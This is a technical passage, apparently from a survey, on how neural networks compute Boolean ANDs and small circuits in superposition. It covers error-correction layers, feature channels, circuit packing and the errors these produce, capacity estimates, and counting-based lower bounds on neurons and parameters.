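The n in these formulas is the number of entries in the stored vector. Each AND has its own threshold unit, so computing all pairs of a million features takes about 1,370 stored dimensions and half a trillion units. In the U-AND construction, n instead counts the neurons that do the computing, and many ANDs share each neuron. The thresholds of Li and colleagues therefore show how narrow a layer can be and still supply the inputs for every gate, but not how few neurons can compute the gates.

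These widths depend not only on the AND task but also on storing each feature as a direction and adding the directions up. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that needs only 2s numbers, the coefficients of the polynomial p(y) = ∏(y − l)², where l runs over the indices of the active features. The value p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't, so the AND of features i and j is true exactly when p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2. Each p(i) is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so one threshold unit per pair is again enough. For ten active features out of a million, this code uses 20 numbers instead of 1,370, but some of them can be as large as 10¹²⁰, and the readout fails unless they are stored almost exactly.

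The network also has to store the results if a later layer will use them. Ten active features make 45 of the half-trillion pairwise ANDs true. If each AND has its own random direction, Li and colleagues' leading-order formula for reading them back gives about 4,600 dimensions, more than three times the width needed to compute them. The width needed for storage grows as s² because the number of true ANDs does.

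## Deep Boolean circuits and the control of accumulated error

Each layer of a deep network computes with the approximate results of the layer before, so errors grow unless some part of the network corrects them. Hänni and colleagues study this problem using Boolean circuits. A circuit has L levels of m gates, and each gate takes one or two bits from the level below and outputs one bit. The network has to represent the output of every level with fewer neurons than the level has gates.

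### How errors grow with depth

Each layer of gates can double the error of its inputs, and storing its outputs in superposition adds interference, typically about 1/√n from every other active feature. If the inputs start with an error of δ and each layer adds another δ, the worst-case error after t layers of gates is (2^(t+1) − 1)·δ. The table uses δ = 1/√n.

| Layers of gates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
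|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 10,000 neurons | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.63 | above 5 |
| Error with 1,000,000 neurons | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.51 |

Once the error reaches 0.5, a true output and a false one can give the same reading. This happens at the fifth layer with 10,000 neurons and at the eighth with a million, so a hundred times the width adds only three layers. This is the worst case, in which all the errors add up. If their signs are random, the errors partly cancel and grow by a factor of about √2 per layer, and with 10,000 neurons the error stays below 0.5 for about ten layers.

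The table counts only the errors in each gate's own two inputs. With superposition, error can also grow in a layer that computes nothing. If a layer reads all m features and writes them back in new random directions, as it would to reorder a list, each inactive feature reads slightly above or below 0, and the layer writes these false values back with the true ones. Better readout weights can't bring the average interference much below 1/√n for n neurons. If the false values have random signs, each rewrite multiplies the typical error by about √(m/n). For 10,000 neurons and a million features this factor is 10, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 after one rewrite and 1 after two.

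### Rounding between layers of gates

Hänni and colleagues alternate gate layers with error correction layers. A gate layer computes the roughly m ANDs that the circuit needs at that level, using a random set of neurons for each chosen pair. An error correction layer then pushes the noisy values back towards 0 or 1 in three steps, without computing anything new.

1. Each feature gets a new random code. On each unit the code is +1 or −1 with a total probability of 1/√(sn), and 0 otherwise, so a feature uses about √(n/s) units.
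2. The layer reads each feature from the old encoding with a weighted sum and adds the result to that feature's units, with the signs given by the code. Both operations are linear, so a single matrix does them together.
3. Each unit rounds its total to a whole number between −2 and 2.

The rounding uses the expression 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 for x below 1/3, 1 for x above 2/3, and linear in between. Four shifted or reflected copies make a staircase from −2 to 2, so each unit consists of eight ReLU neurons.

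If the incoming values had no errors, every total would be a whole number, because it would be a sum of a few +1s and −1s. Rounding therefore removes all the noise on a unit as long as that noise is below 1/3. The error after the layer then comes only from overlaps between the new codes. With 10,000 units and four active features, each feature has 50 units and shares an average of 0.25 units with any other feature. One shared unit changes the readout by 1/50 (0.02). In general, the new error is about √(s/n), up to a logarithmic factor, however large the old error was. The rounding can also fail if three or more active features use the same unit and their total exceeds 2. Hänni and colleagues show that such collisions are rare enough to be harmless if s is below n^(1/3).

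The noise must stay below 1/3, which limits the number of features m. A unit belongs to the codes of about m/√(sn) features and collects the readout errors of all of them. If each error is about √(s/n) and the signs are random, the noise on a unit is about √m·s^(1/4)/n^(3/4). For fixed s, this is small only if m is well below n^1.5. A single random-subset layer with inputs in superposition has the same exponent.

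The constants are unfavourable, though. For nearly every unit to round correctly, suppose the limit of 1/3 must be four standard deviations away. With four active features, m must then be below about n^1.5/290. This allows only about 3,500 features at 10,000 units, and the layer handles more features than units only above roughly 80,000 units. Counting eight neurons per unit raises this break-even point much further. The estimate also understates the incoming error, because the number of true ANDs can grow as s², so a gate layer leaves errors of about s/√n, not √(s/n).

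The method depends on the values being bits. Rounding to the nearest whole number cannot correct errors in continuous values, which limits the method when a network has to run many small non-Boolean circuits side by side.

### What the n^1.5 result covers

By the theorem, a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) and depth 2L can emulate any circuit with m gates per level and L levels, where L can be as large as any fixed power of m. Equivalently, for fixed s, a network of width n can emulate circuits of width about n^1.5. The output is ε-linearly represented on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is s-sparse.

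"Negligible" here means that the fraction falls faster than any inverse power of m, so adding it up over polynomially many layers still gives a negligible total. This is why the network can be so deep. If s is fixed, the counting argument used for U-AND applies again and shows that some choice of weights works on every such input. If s grows as a power of m, there are too many inputs for that argument. Because the weights are random, an input that someone picks without knowing them will almost certainly work, even if that person is trying to make the network fail. Someone who knows the weights could search for an input that fails.

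The sparsity condition applies to every level of the circuit, not only to its input. It excludes circuits with many NOT or NOR gates, because these output 1 whenever their inputs are inactive, and sparse inputs are inactive nearly all the time.

The factor s² also limits the saving, because the network has fewer neurons than the circuit has gates per level only if s is below m^(1/6), even ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. For a million gates per level, this means fewer than ten active features. Hänni and colleagues do not derive the factor in their sketch, but it is consistent with their bounds for the two layers. The correction layer has to tolerate the gate layer's error of s/√n, and combining the two bounds gives a factor of s^(5/3), slightly smaller than s².

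Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The main text argues in a few sentences that one layer can compute the ANDs, that stacking such layers might make the error grow exponentially, and that a correction layer after each one prevents this. It cites the U-AND theorem for the gate layers, but the construction that fits is the appendix's one for chosen pairs, which has an unproved balancing step. The sketch also doesn't explain how the network carries the inputs forward, which gates such as OR require, though that gap is probably easy to fill. The error correction layer is the best supported part, since it has its own fairly detailed proof. Shi and colleagues also warn against confusing the n^1.5 theorem with the same paper's informal estimate that a layer can probably compute with about n² features.

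### Computing exactly with feature channels

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit remove the error completely after each stage instead of keeping it small. Their basic construction takes m inputs, at most two of them active, and computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs.

Each feature gets a random code of zeros and ones, with about log m ones, and the activation vector is the sum of the codes of the active features. To read a feature, the network averages the neurons where its code is one. This average is at least 1 for an active feature and at most about 1/log m for an inactive one, because an inactive feature's code shares very few neurons with the codes of the active features.

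Thresholding each readout would recover every bit but take one neuron per feature, so Adler and Shavit route the readouts back onto n neurons before every nonlinear step. Each stage has four linear maps, which read the inputs, route them to the neurons that compute the gates, read the gates, and write the results in a new code. Thresholds follow the second and fourth maps. Adler and Shavit multiply the first two maps together beforehand, and likewise the last two, so the finished network contains only n × n matrices.

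Two ReLU steps make a threshold that removes small errors from a noisy bit x. The network computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), which is exactly 0 if x is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if x is at least 3/4. If every neuron's noise is below 1/4 at these points, the next stage starts from exact bits.

### A nine-neuron example

How the network should route an input depends on the number of gates that input takes part in, which Adler and Shavit call its feature influence. (For functions other than AND, it is the number of outputs that can change when the input changes.) When influence is low, each gate can have its own feature channel (an "output channel" in their paper), a small set of neurons to which the network routes all of that gate's inputs.

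A toy layer shows how channels can share neurons. Nine neurons are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid. If diagonals wrap around the edges, the grid has twelve lines of three neurons: three rows, three columns and six diagonals. Any two lines share at most one neuron. The layer computes twelve AND gates, each with its own two inputs and its own line as a channel. Every input adds 1 to the three neurons in its gate's channel, and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs 1 only if it receives two active inputs. A gate's readout is the average output of the neurons in its channel.

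Let the top row be the channel for "a AND b", the middle row the channel for a gate with input c, and the left column the channel for a gate with input d.

| Active inputs | Neurons that fire | Readout of "a AND b" | Readouts of the other eleven gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 0 | all 0 |
| a and c | none | 0 | all 0 |
| a and d | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 for three gates, 0 for eight |
| a and b | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/3 for nine gates, 0 for two |

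The readout is always 1 for a true AND and at most 1/3 for a false one. Subtracting 1/6 from every readout leaves an error of at most 1/6, which is below 1/4, the smallest error a weighted sum of the inputs can achieve. So nine neurons compute twelve ANDs, with 24 inputs in total.

The layer works because each input takes part in only one gate. Suppose a also belongs to the middle row's gate and d also belongs to the middle column's gate. When a and d are active, neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5 all fire. Two of the three neurons in the top row are on, so the output for "a AND b" is 2/3 even though b is inactive.

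Nine neurons are also too few to pass the results to the next stage. When a and b are active, nine false gates each output 1/3. If the next stage writes every output onto three neurons, these false values add up to 9 across the nine neurons, an average of 1 per neuron, which is as large as the true signal. A larger layer avoids this because a smaller share of the channels overlap.

### Why the limit on influence is the fourth root

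In the full construction, a channel is a random set of about log m′ neurons in a layer of about √m′·log m′. An input with an influence of m′^(1/4) feeds about m′^(1/4)·log m′ neurons. Two such inputs, when active, share about log m′ neurons by chance, so about as many neurons fire falsely as make up one true channel. Adler and Shavit show that this noise is small enough after the averaging and rewriting. They estimate the average noise on a neuron as proportional to m′^1.5·log³m′/n³, so doubling the width n cuts it to an eighth. If the influence were ten times higher, a hundred times as many neurons would fire falsely, and the threshold could no longer remove the noise.

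An input is light if it takes part in at most m′^(1/4) gates and heavy otherwise. For a million gates, the threshold is about 32. Each gate then belongs to one of three groups, and each group gets its own block of neurons.

- For two light inputs, the gate has a feature channel.
- For two heavy inputs, the block is essentially the random-subset layer for U-AND, in which an input's neurons don't depend on its gates. It works here because there can't be many heavy inputs: m′ gates have only 2m′ places for inputs, so at most 2m′^(3/4) inputs can each fill more than m′^(1/4) of them.
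- For one heavy and one light input, the heavy input has a random set of neurons and the light input uses random neurons from the sets of its heavy partners.

The last arrangement fails when a heavy input has more than √m′ gates, because it would put too many light inputs in one set. Adler and Shavit give these "super heavy" inputs codes that do not overlap, and let each reach a constant fraction of the neurons in the block. If two of them are active, many neurons fire falsely. One extra neuron detects this and switches off the block by sending a large negative signal. No result is lost, because with only two active inputs the only AND that can be true is the one between the two super heavy inputs, and the block for heavy pairs computes it.

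### Width, sparsity and depth of the exact construction

The construction needs O(√m′·log m′) neurons and a constant number of layers per stage. The abstract gives a smaller width, O(√(m′·log m′)), but the theorems in the body prove only the larger one. The abstract's parameter count, O(m′·log²m′), fits the larger width, because a layer has n² weights. The smaller width matches the lower bound that Adler and Shavit prove for this task, so the width proved in the body exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m′), or about 4.5 for a million gates.

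The random choices may produce a faulty network, but the builder can test the finished network on every pair of active inputs and make new random choices if any result is wrong. A network that passes is correct on every admissible input, and any number of stages can follow one another without accumulating errors.

With at most two active features, however, a stack of pure AND stages outputs only zeros after the first stage, because two active inputs make at most one AND true and a single active feature makes none true. A useful deep computation must either copy features forward as well or allow more than two active features at once.

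The construction needs a much wider network when more features are active. The main obstacle is the detector, which switches off the block that should compute a light input's ANDs when two super heavy inputs are also active. Adler and Shavit solve this by making pairs of copies of the network and sending each input at random to one copy in every pair. With enough copies, any two active inputs end up together in some copy without the other active inputs. A detector silences copies that contain too many active inputs, and the network adds up the remaining results and caps the sum at 1. Each pair of copies isolates a given pair of active inputs with probability 1/2^(s−1), so the number of copies has to grow exponentially with s. The width increases by a factor of O(s·2^s·log m).

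For a million inputs and a million gates, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1, the basic width is about 20,000 neurons. At s = 3 the extra factor is 480, which gives 9.6 million neurons, far more than one per gate. At this size, the bound gives a saving only for two active features, though it doesn't rule out a better design. The same copies also allow ANDs of k inputs, through a tree of pairwise ANDs, with about log k times the depth.

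### Comparing the two constructions

Both results concern hand-designed weights, though Adler and Shavit, with a third author, later reported that small networks learn feature channels in training. The two results make different compromises.

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Width for m gates per level, few active features | m^(2/3), times unspecified powers of log m | √m · log m |
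| Extra factor for s active features | s² | s · 2^s · log m |
| Depth for L levels | 2L | a constant times L |
| Values after each level | within a small error of 0 or 1 | exactly 0 or 1 |
| Inputs covered | all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs | every input with at most s active features |
| Status of the argument | sketch, with a fuller proof for error correction | proofs for two active features, outline for more |

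The difference between the exponents 2/3 and 1/2 comes mainly from the type of error each design has to handle. Hänni and colleagues let each of the m readouts be slightly wrong, and each neuron collects many of these errors. Adler and Shavit start each stage from exact bits in very sparse codes. With two active features, only about 2·log m neurons are nonzero, so most inactive features share no neuron with an active one and read exactly 0. This requires the input to be an almost perfect copy of the intended code, while the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues works on any activation vector with sufficiently accurate readouts, whatever code produced it.

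For a million gates, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m·log₂m is 20,000, and the second becomes smaller only above roughly 600 million gates. These figures leave out the constants in both formulas and the unspecified logarithms in the first, so it is unclear which design is smaller at realistic sizes. The dependence on s is clearer. For ten active features, s² is 100 while s·2^s·log₂m is about 200,000 at a million features, so the design of Hänni and colleagues degrades much more slowly as inputs become less sparse.

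## Many small networks packed into one larger network

An AND gate is a very small computation with a yes/no output. Trained networks presumably also contain larger computations, which use several neurons per layer and continuous values whose errors rounding can't correct. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel ask how many such computations one network can hold. They consider T small networks, which they call circuits, each trained or designed for its own task. Each circuit has c neurons per layer, and at most z of the T circuits are active (receive a nonzero input) at a time.

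If every circuit has its own neurons, a network of width n holds n/c circuits of width c. Bushnaq and Mendel argue that circuits can share neurons, and that the number that fit then depends on the large network's parameter count instead of its neuron count. By their estimate, holding T circuits of P parameters each, with at most z active at once, takes about z·T·P parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Since parameter count grows with the square of width, a network of width n can hold about n²/(z·c²) circuits.

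### The 2024 construction and its mistake

The 2024 version uses residual networks, in which every layer reads from a shared vector (the residual stream) and adds its output back to it. Each circuit stores its values in a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. In each layer of the large network, about log n neurons copy each circuit neuron, and averaging the copies recovers its value.

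Circuits interfere in two ways. First, a copy can be wrong when another active circuit uses the same neuron, but if few circuits are active, most copies are right and their average is accurate. Second, the circuits' subspaces overlap, so inactive circuits receive small false inputs from active ones. Each neuron in the large network serves many circuits, so it adds up their false inputs. Bushnaq and Mendel found that this second kind of interference limits the capacity.

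Bushnaq and Mendel made a mistake in how they handled multiple layers. A circuit's input at any layer consists of the correct value, new interference from active circuits and the error left over from earlier layers. They estimated the new interference but assumed the leftover error would stay small. This is harmless in a single layer, where nothing is left over. One commenter calculated the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in June 2025. According to a note now on the original post, some of its mathematics was wrong, but not in a way that changes the main conclusions much.

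### What the corrected construction assumes

The corrected version has no residual stream. Each layer multiplies the previous activation vector by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU, in the circuits as well as in the large network, and all the networks have the same depth. It relies on these assumptions:

- The number of active circuits, z, is far below n/c.
- All neurons of an inactive circuit output 0.
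- An inactive circuit tolerates noise, so a small disturbance to its values in one layer leaves its neurons at 0 in the next.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so errors from different circuits have unrelated signs.
- An active circuit doesn't amplify noise relative to its signal.

The last assumption comes from a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), which points out that the construction already needed it. The second and fourth assumptions mainly simplify the construction.

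Noise tolerance matters most, and many useful circuits lack it. For example, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector turns a tiny false input into an equally tiny false output. To make it tolerant, the designer can add two neurons that signal whether the circuit is on, and hold the other neurons below their threshold when it is off. This raises the circuit's width from c to c + 2. Because capacity falls with the square of c, the change cuts capacity by about 30% for circuits of width 10 and by 75% for circuits of width 2.

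The setup also assumes that the circuits are independent and that the same ones stay active from the first layer to the last. In a real network, early computations probably determine which later ones run. Bushnaq and Mendel note that circuits could be chained so that some take their inputs from others, but the corrected error calculation doesn't cover this case.

### How the circuits share neurons

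The construction has four steps.

1. Divide each layer of the large network into c blocks of n/c neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this keeps them from ever sharing a large-network neuron.
2. Within a block, give each circuit a set of S neurons, chosen so that the sets of any two circuits share at most one neuron. Each circuit uses the same pattern in all c blocks.
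3. To write a circuit neuron's value, send it to all S copies. To read it, average the copies. For each circuit, the large network reads the old values, multiplies them by the circuit's own weights and writes the results into the next layer. These operations are all linear, so the products for all T circuits add up to a single n × n matrix.
4. Reassign the sets at random in every layer. Otherwise circuits would keep the same neighbours throughout the network, and their errors would reinforce each other. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed the need for this only when they wrote the code.

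Evenly spaced sets can satisfy the condition in step 2. With S = 3, neurons 1, 2 and 3 form a set with spacing 1, and neurons 1, 4 and 7 form a set with spacing 3. Members of the first set are one or two places apart and members of the second are three or six apart, so no pair of neurons can belong to both. A spacing of 2 would not work alongside a spacing of 1, because neurons 1 and 3 would appear together in both the set 1, 2, 3 and the set 1, 3, 5. Linsefors and Bushnaq choose the allowed spacings by their prime factors.

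The condition limits the number of copies, T, because each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in a block and no two circuits can use the same pair. This means T·S(S − 1) can't exceed (n/c)(n/c − 1). The 3 × 3 grid in the nine-neuron example reaches this limit, since its twelve lines of three neurons give 12 × 6 = 9 × 8. The spacing rule gives fewer copies than the limit allows.

### Embedding overlap

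The embedding overlap error comes from active circuits that share neurons with the circuit being read. In any block, two circuits share a neuron with probability about S²c/n. If they do and one is active, it disturbs one of the other's S copies, changing the average by 1/S of the active circuit's value. The mean squared disturbance relative to the signal is therefore (S²c/n)·(1/S²) = c/n. With z active circuits, the typical error is √(zc/n) for an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)c/n) for an active one.

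Redundancy does not reduce the typical error, because the number of copies, S, cancels out. It only protects against unlucky overlaps between circuits. A circuit that shares a neuron with all z active circuits has an error of about z/S, so S must be well above z if the network has to work on every input.

### Propagation from layer to layer

The 2024 calculation omits the propagation error. This error grows like the error of features that a layer rewrites in new random directions, with the Tc circuit neurons in place of the m features. Without protection, it would therefore be multiplied by √(Tc/n) at each layer, a factor that exceeds 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons. For 10,000 circuits of width 10 in a layer of 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 3.2.

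Noise tolerance prevents most of this growth. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives nothing but noise, and stays at 0 if the noise is below its threshold. Noise gets through only where an active circuit has lifted a neuron above the threshold. An inactive circuit has few such neurons, so its error stays near √(zc/n) at every layer. An active circuit has lifted many of its own copies above the threshold, so it picks up noise from all the inactive circuits that share them. The resulting error is

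√(Tc/n) × √(zc/n) = √(zTc²/n²).

The factor √T appears because an inactive circuit's weights stay in the matrix even when its activations are zero, so they still carry noise from the previous layer into the next. The T circuits make independent contributions of random sign, so their total grows as √T. The overlap error comes only from the z active circuits.

The readings entering the first ReLU layer are exact because the designer chooses how the inputs are embedded and can apply each circuit's first weight matrix in advance. The first layer therefore has no errors to propagate. The overlap error appears in its output, and the second layer spreads it. Each later layer adds a new error of the same size, so the typical error of an active circuit after layer l is √((l − 1)·zTc²/n²).

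The table gives the leading term for n = 10,000, c = 10 and T = 10,000, with an active circuit's signal set to 1.

| Layer | Active circuit, z = 1 | Active circuit, z = 10 | Inactive circuit, z = 1 | Inactive circuit, z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Errors in the active circuits grow with the square root of the depth, much more slowly than in uncorrected Boolean circuits, where they double with each layer. But the construction never removes these errors. If the allowed error is fixed, the number of circuits that fit is inversely proportional to the number of layers after the first, unless the circuits correct their own values.

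A toy model with a single computing layer is not subject to the propagation error, so it may learn a solution that would fail in a deeper network. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of such models to imitate the conditions in later layers.

### ReLU activation

The ReLU activation error arises when interference turns an active circuit's copies on or off at the wrong time. Suppose a copy should receive −0.3 and output 0, but noise of 0.5 raises its input to 0.2. Its output is then wrong by 0.2. If the copy should receive 0.3 and noise of −0.5 turns it off, its output is wrong by 0.3. Both errors are smaller than the noise. The estimates for the other two errors already include all of that noise, so the ReLU activation error adds nothing to the total.

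### How many circuits fit

The propagation error is the largest of the three, so the average error is small only if zTc²/n² is small. Here Tc² is the number of weights per layer in all the circuits combined, and n² is the number per layer in the large network. When one circuit is active at a time, this means the circuits together can't have more weights than the large network, as information theory would also lead one to expect.

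A guarantee for every input is more demanding. The T circuits can be active in about T^z combinations, and the error must be small in all of them. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution, for which the largest of N draws is about √(2·ln N) standard deviations. Since ln(T^z) = z·ln T, the condition becomes that z²·log T·Tc²/n² must be small. One factor of z comes from the number of active circuits making noise, and the other from the number of combinations to be covered. Ignoring logarithms, about

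T = n²/(z²c²)

circuits fit. The calculation is approximate, since the neurons that circuits share are fixed and the errors on different inputs are therefore not fully independent.

For n = 10,000 and c = 10, giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 1,000 circuits. The table compares this with the number the conditions allow. The middle three rows set the relevant expression equal to 1, which is generous because the expression should be small. The last row keeps the constants, counts the combinations more exactly and requires the largest error at layer 2 to be at most half the signal.

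| Requirement | z = 1 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons, no error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average error, zTc²/n² = 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Every input, ignoring the logarithm | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Every input, with the natural logarithm | 88,000 | 1,400 |
| Largest error at most 0.5 | 13,000 | 290 |

With one active circuit, sharing neurons clearly allows more circuits than dedicated neurons do, even in the last row. With ten, the estimate without the logarithm is ten times the number that dedicated neurons allow, but the logarithm reduces this to 1.4 times. With the constants included, sharing allows fewer circuits than dedicated neurons do. In the fourth row of the table, the number of circuits falls to 1,000 at about z = 12, so a network of this size that must work on every input gains nothing from sharing when more than about a dozen circuits are active.

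The network can hold more circuits if it only has to work on almost all inputs, because then only the ten circuits active on a typical input need small propagation errors. The same kind of estimate allows about 5,000 circuits.

With 10,000 circuits, the limit on copies means S can be at most 10. If z = 10 circuits are active and an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of them, the inactive circuit's reading can be off by z/S = 1, which makes it look fully active. Keeping this error below 0.25 requires S above 40, which leaves room for fewer than 640 circuits.

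The conditions also leave out the noise on individual neurons. The threshold acts on each copy before averaging, when the noise is √S times the averaged noise. With 10,000 circuits, ten copies and ten active circuits, each neuron serves 100 circuits and receives noise about as large as the signal. Neurons that should stay off would then turn on and let through more noise. The follow-up tests found this kind of runaway noise growth at a smaller size. With n = 1,000 and c = 4, *Rotations in Superposition* reports that even about 2n/c circuits, twice as many as would fit if each had its own neurons, were hard to fit.

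Some of these problems disappear if exactly one circuit is ever active. For that case, *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes an error-free scheme that passes the active circuit's values back and forth between blocks of neurons and silences all the other blocks.

### Comparison with storage and with Boolean circuits

A layer can store the values of far more circuits than it can compute on. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the storage limit is about e^(n/(8zc))/c circuits when z are active. This advantage shrinks quickly as more circuits become active. For n = 10,000 and c = 10, the estimate is about 10⁵³ circuits with one active, but only about 27,000 with ten active.

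For fixed c and z, the number of circuits that fit grows as n² up to logarithms, as does the upper limit of O(n²/log n) computed features from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The n² growth is faster than the n^1.5 gates per level that Hänni and colleagues obtain for Boolean circuits. Much of the difference comes from how many neurons each small computation uses. A feature in their error correction layer uses about √n units, while a circuit neuron here uses only S copies, and S can stay small as n grows. If S were about √n, noise on individual neurons would reduce the capacity to about n^1.5. Linsefors and Bushnaq get the n² figure by estimating leading-order errors and don't present it as a theorem.

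### Would trained networks use few neurons per circuit?

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that any network computing in superposition over several layers will confine each circuit to a small fraction of its neurons. They argue that a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit spread over most of the neurons would collect noise from nearly all the other circuits. Linsefors has some preliminary evidence for this from toy models with one computing layer, in which circuits connected sparsely to neurons only when she added noise to the inputs. She describes the work as unfinished and thinks the loss she used, squared error, is probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

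The prediction is about connections, not how often neurons fire. In the construction, few neurons are active on any input, but about 20% of neurons are active in the language model GPT-2. Linsefors and Bushnaq don't regard this mismatch as evidence against superposition, because neurons can apply a threshold to suppress noise without being silent. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant when x is below 0 or above 1, so a pair of neurons can block small disturbances while both are firing.

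## Lower bounds on neurons and parameters

Each construction so far proves that some width is enough. Proving that a smaller width is not enough requires ruling out every possible choice of weights. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024, revised February 2026) does this by comparing the number of functions a network must be able to compute with the number of ways to set its weights. This counting argument relies on almost no details of how neural networks work.

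### Counting functions

Adler and Shavit define a parameter-driven algorithm as a fixed procedure that takes an input and a string of bits, called the parameters, that determines which function it computes. A neural network with a fixed width, depth and activation function is an example, since its weights determine which list of ANDs it computes.

Suppose the procedure must be able to compute every function in a family of K functions without errors. Each function needs different parameters, because the same procedure with the same parameters always gives the same outputs. B bits of parameters have only 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂K.

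Adler and Shavit's theorem also covers the case where some functions have shorter parameter strings than others, and states that almost every function needs at least log₂K bits. This bound is a few bits too high if the strings can have any length, but fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂K.

For pairwise ANDs, the family contains every way of choosing m′ different pairs of the m inputs and assigning them to the m′ outputs. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. The first output can be assigned any of them, the second any of the remaining 499,499, and so on. For 10,000 outputs, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible assignments is about 189,000 bits, or nearly 19 bits per AND. At 8 bits per weight, that takes about 23,600 weights. If they form one square matrix, the layer needs at least 154 neurons.

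A network with one neuron per AND would have 10,000 neurons, but listing the two inputs of each neuron takes about 199,000 bits, only 5% above the minimum. Nearly all of the ten million possible input weights are zero, so the information is in which weights are nonzero. In this example, superposition can reduce the number of neurons but can hardly reduce the number of bits needed to describe the network.

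The minimum depends on what counts as a different function.

| What the network must be able to compute (1,000 inputs, 10,000 ANDs) | Bits | Neurons, for one square matrix of 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of ANDs, in any order | 189,000 | 154 |
| One given set of ANDs, in any order | 118,000 | 122 |
| Any set of ANDs, in whatever order suits the network | 71,000 | 95 |

Most of the 189,000 bits specify the order of the outputs, not which ANDs the network computes. Whether the order should count is debatable. If the next layer's weights are fixed, each result has to be in the right place, but if they are adjustable, they can be set to match any order. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the limits on tasks where order doesn't matter.

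Ignoring the order usually lowers the bound by only a constant factor. For a million inputs and a million ANDs, the minimum drops from about 39 bits per AND to about 20. The bound is still of order m′·log m as long as m′ is smaller than the number of pairs by a factor of some positive power of m. If the network must compute a constant fraction of all pairs, such as half, the bound falls to order m′. If it must compute all of them, only one set is possible and the bound is zero.

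### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks make errors, so two networks meant to compute different functions might behave identically. If the errors are random and each answer is right more than half the time, running the network repeatedly reveals the right answer, so the bound doesn't change. The difficult case is a network that always gives the same wrong answer on some inputs.

Adler and Shavit prove their lower bound on parameters using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most strings of k bits have no description much shorter than k bits, because there are too few short descriptions. The proof turns a network with too few parameters into a method for compressing such strings.

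1. A sender and a receiver agree in advance on the architecture and on a numbered list of 2^k functions.
2. To send a string of k bits, the sender reads it as a number, takes the function with that number and transmits the parameters that make the network compute it.
3. The receiver runs the network on every input, recognises the function and recovers the string from its number.

If most of the functions needed clearly fewer than k bits of parameters, this method would compress most strings, which is impossible.

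Errors interfere with the third step because the receiver sees a function that differs from the intended one on up to a fraction ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit handle this as error-correcting codes do, by keeping only functions that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. The network's behaviour is then closer to the intended function than to any other on the list, so the receiver can still identify the intended function. The bound becomes the logarithm of the size of this reduced list.

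The reduced list can be very small. If all the functions in a family differ only on a single input, a network with no parameters can be right on every other input for all of them. ANDs have a similar problem. With 10,000 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 input features, an input that activates two random features makes one of the ANDs true only 2% of the time, so a network that always outputs zeros is right on 98% of such inputs.

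Adler and Shavit therefore fix a set of m′ pairs and test the network only on the m′ inputs that activate exactly one of these pairs. On each test input, a single output should be 1. The functions in the family differ in the order of the outputs. Greedily selecting from the m′! possible orders yields at least ((1 − 2ε)·m′)! that are far enough apart.

For 10,000 ANDs and errors on up to 10% of the test inputs, this means 8,000! orders. The minimum is about 92,000 bits, or 108 neurons, compared with 118,000 bits and 122 neurons without errors. For any fixed ε below one half, the minimum number of bits still grows as m′·log m′. When the order doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound that grows as m′ and holds only for error rates below 1/8 and at most half of all pairs.

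An input counts as an error if any of the m′ outputs is wrong, so a 10% error rate is stricter than it sounds. A network that got each output right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would fail on almost every test input.

### From bits to neurons and features

The parameter bound applies whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. Converting it into a bound on neurons requires knowing how many weights the network has. Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, so the network has order n² bits of parameters. Since it needs at least order m′·log m′ bits, its width n must be at least of order √(m′·log m′). Equivalently, a network of width n can compute at most order n²/log n features.

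For example, a single weight matrix for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 8-bit weights, has 800 million bits. If the layer must be able to compute any list of pairwise ANDs of a million inputs, specifying each AND takes about 39 bits, so the formula limits the list to about 20 million ANDs, 2,000 times the number of neurons.

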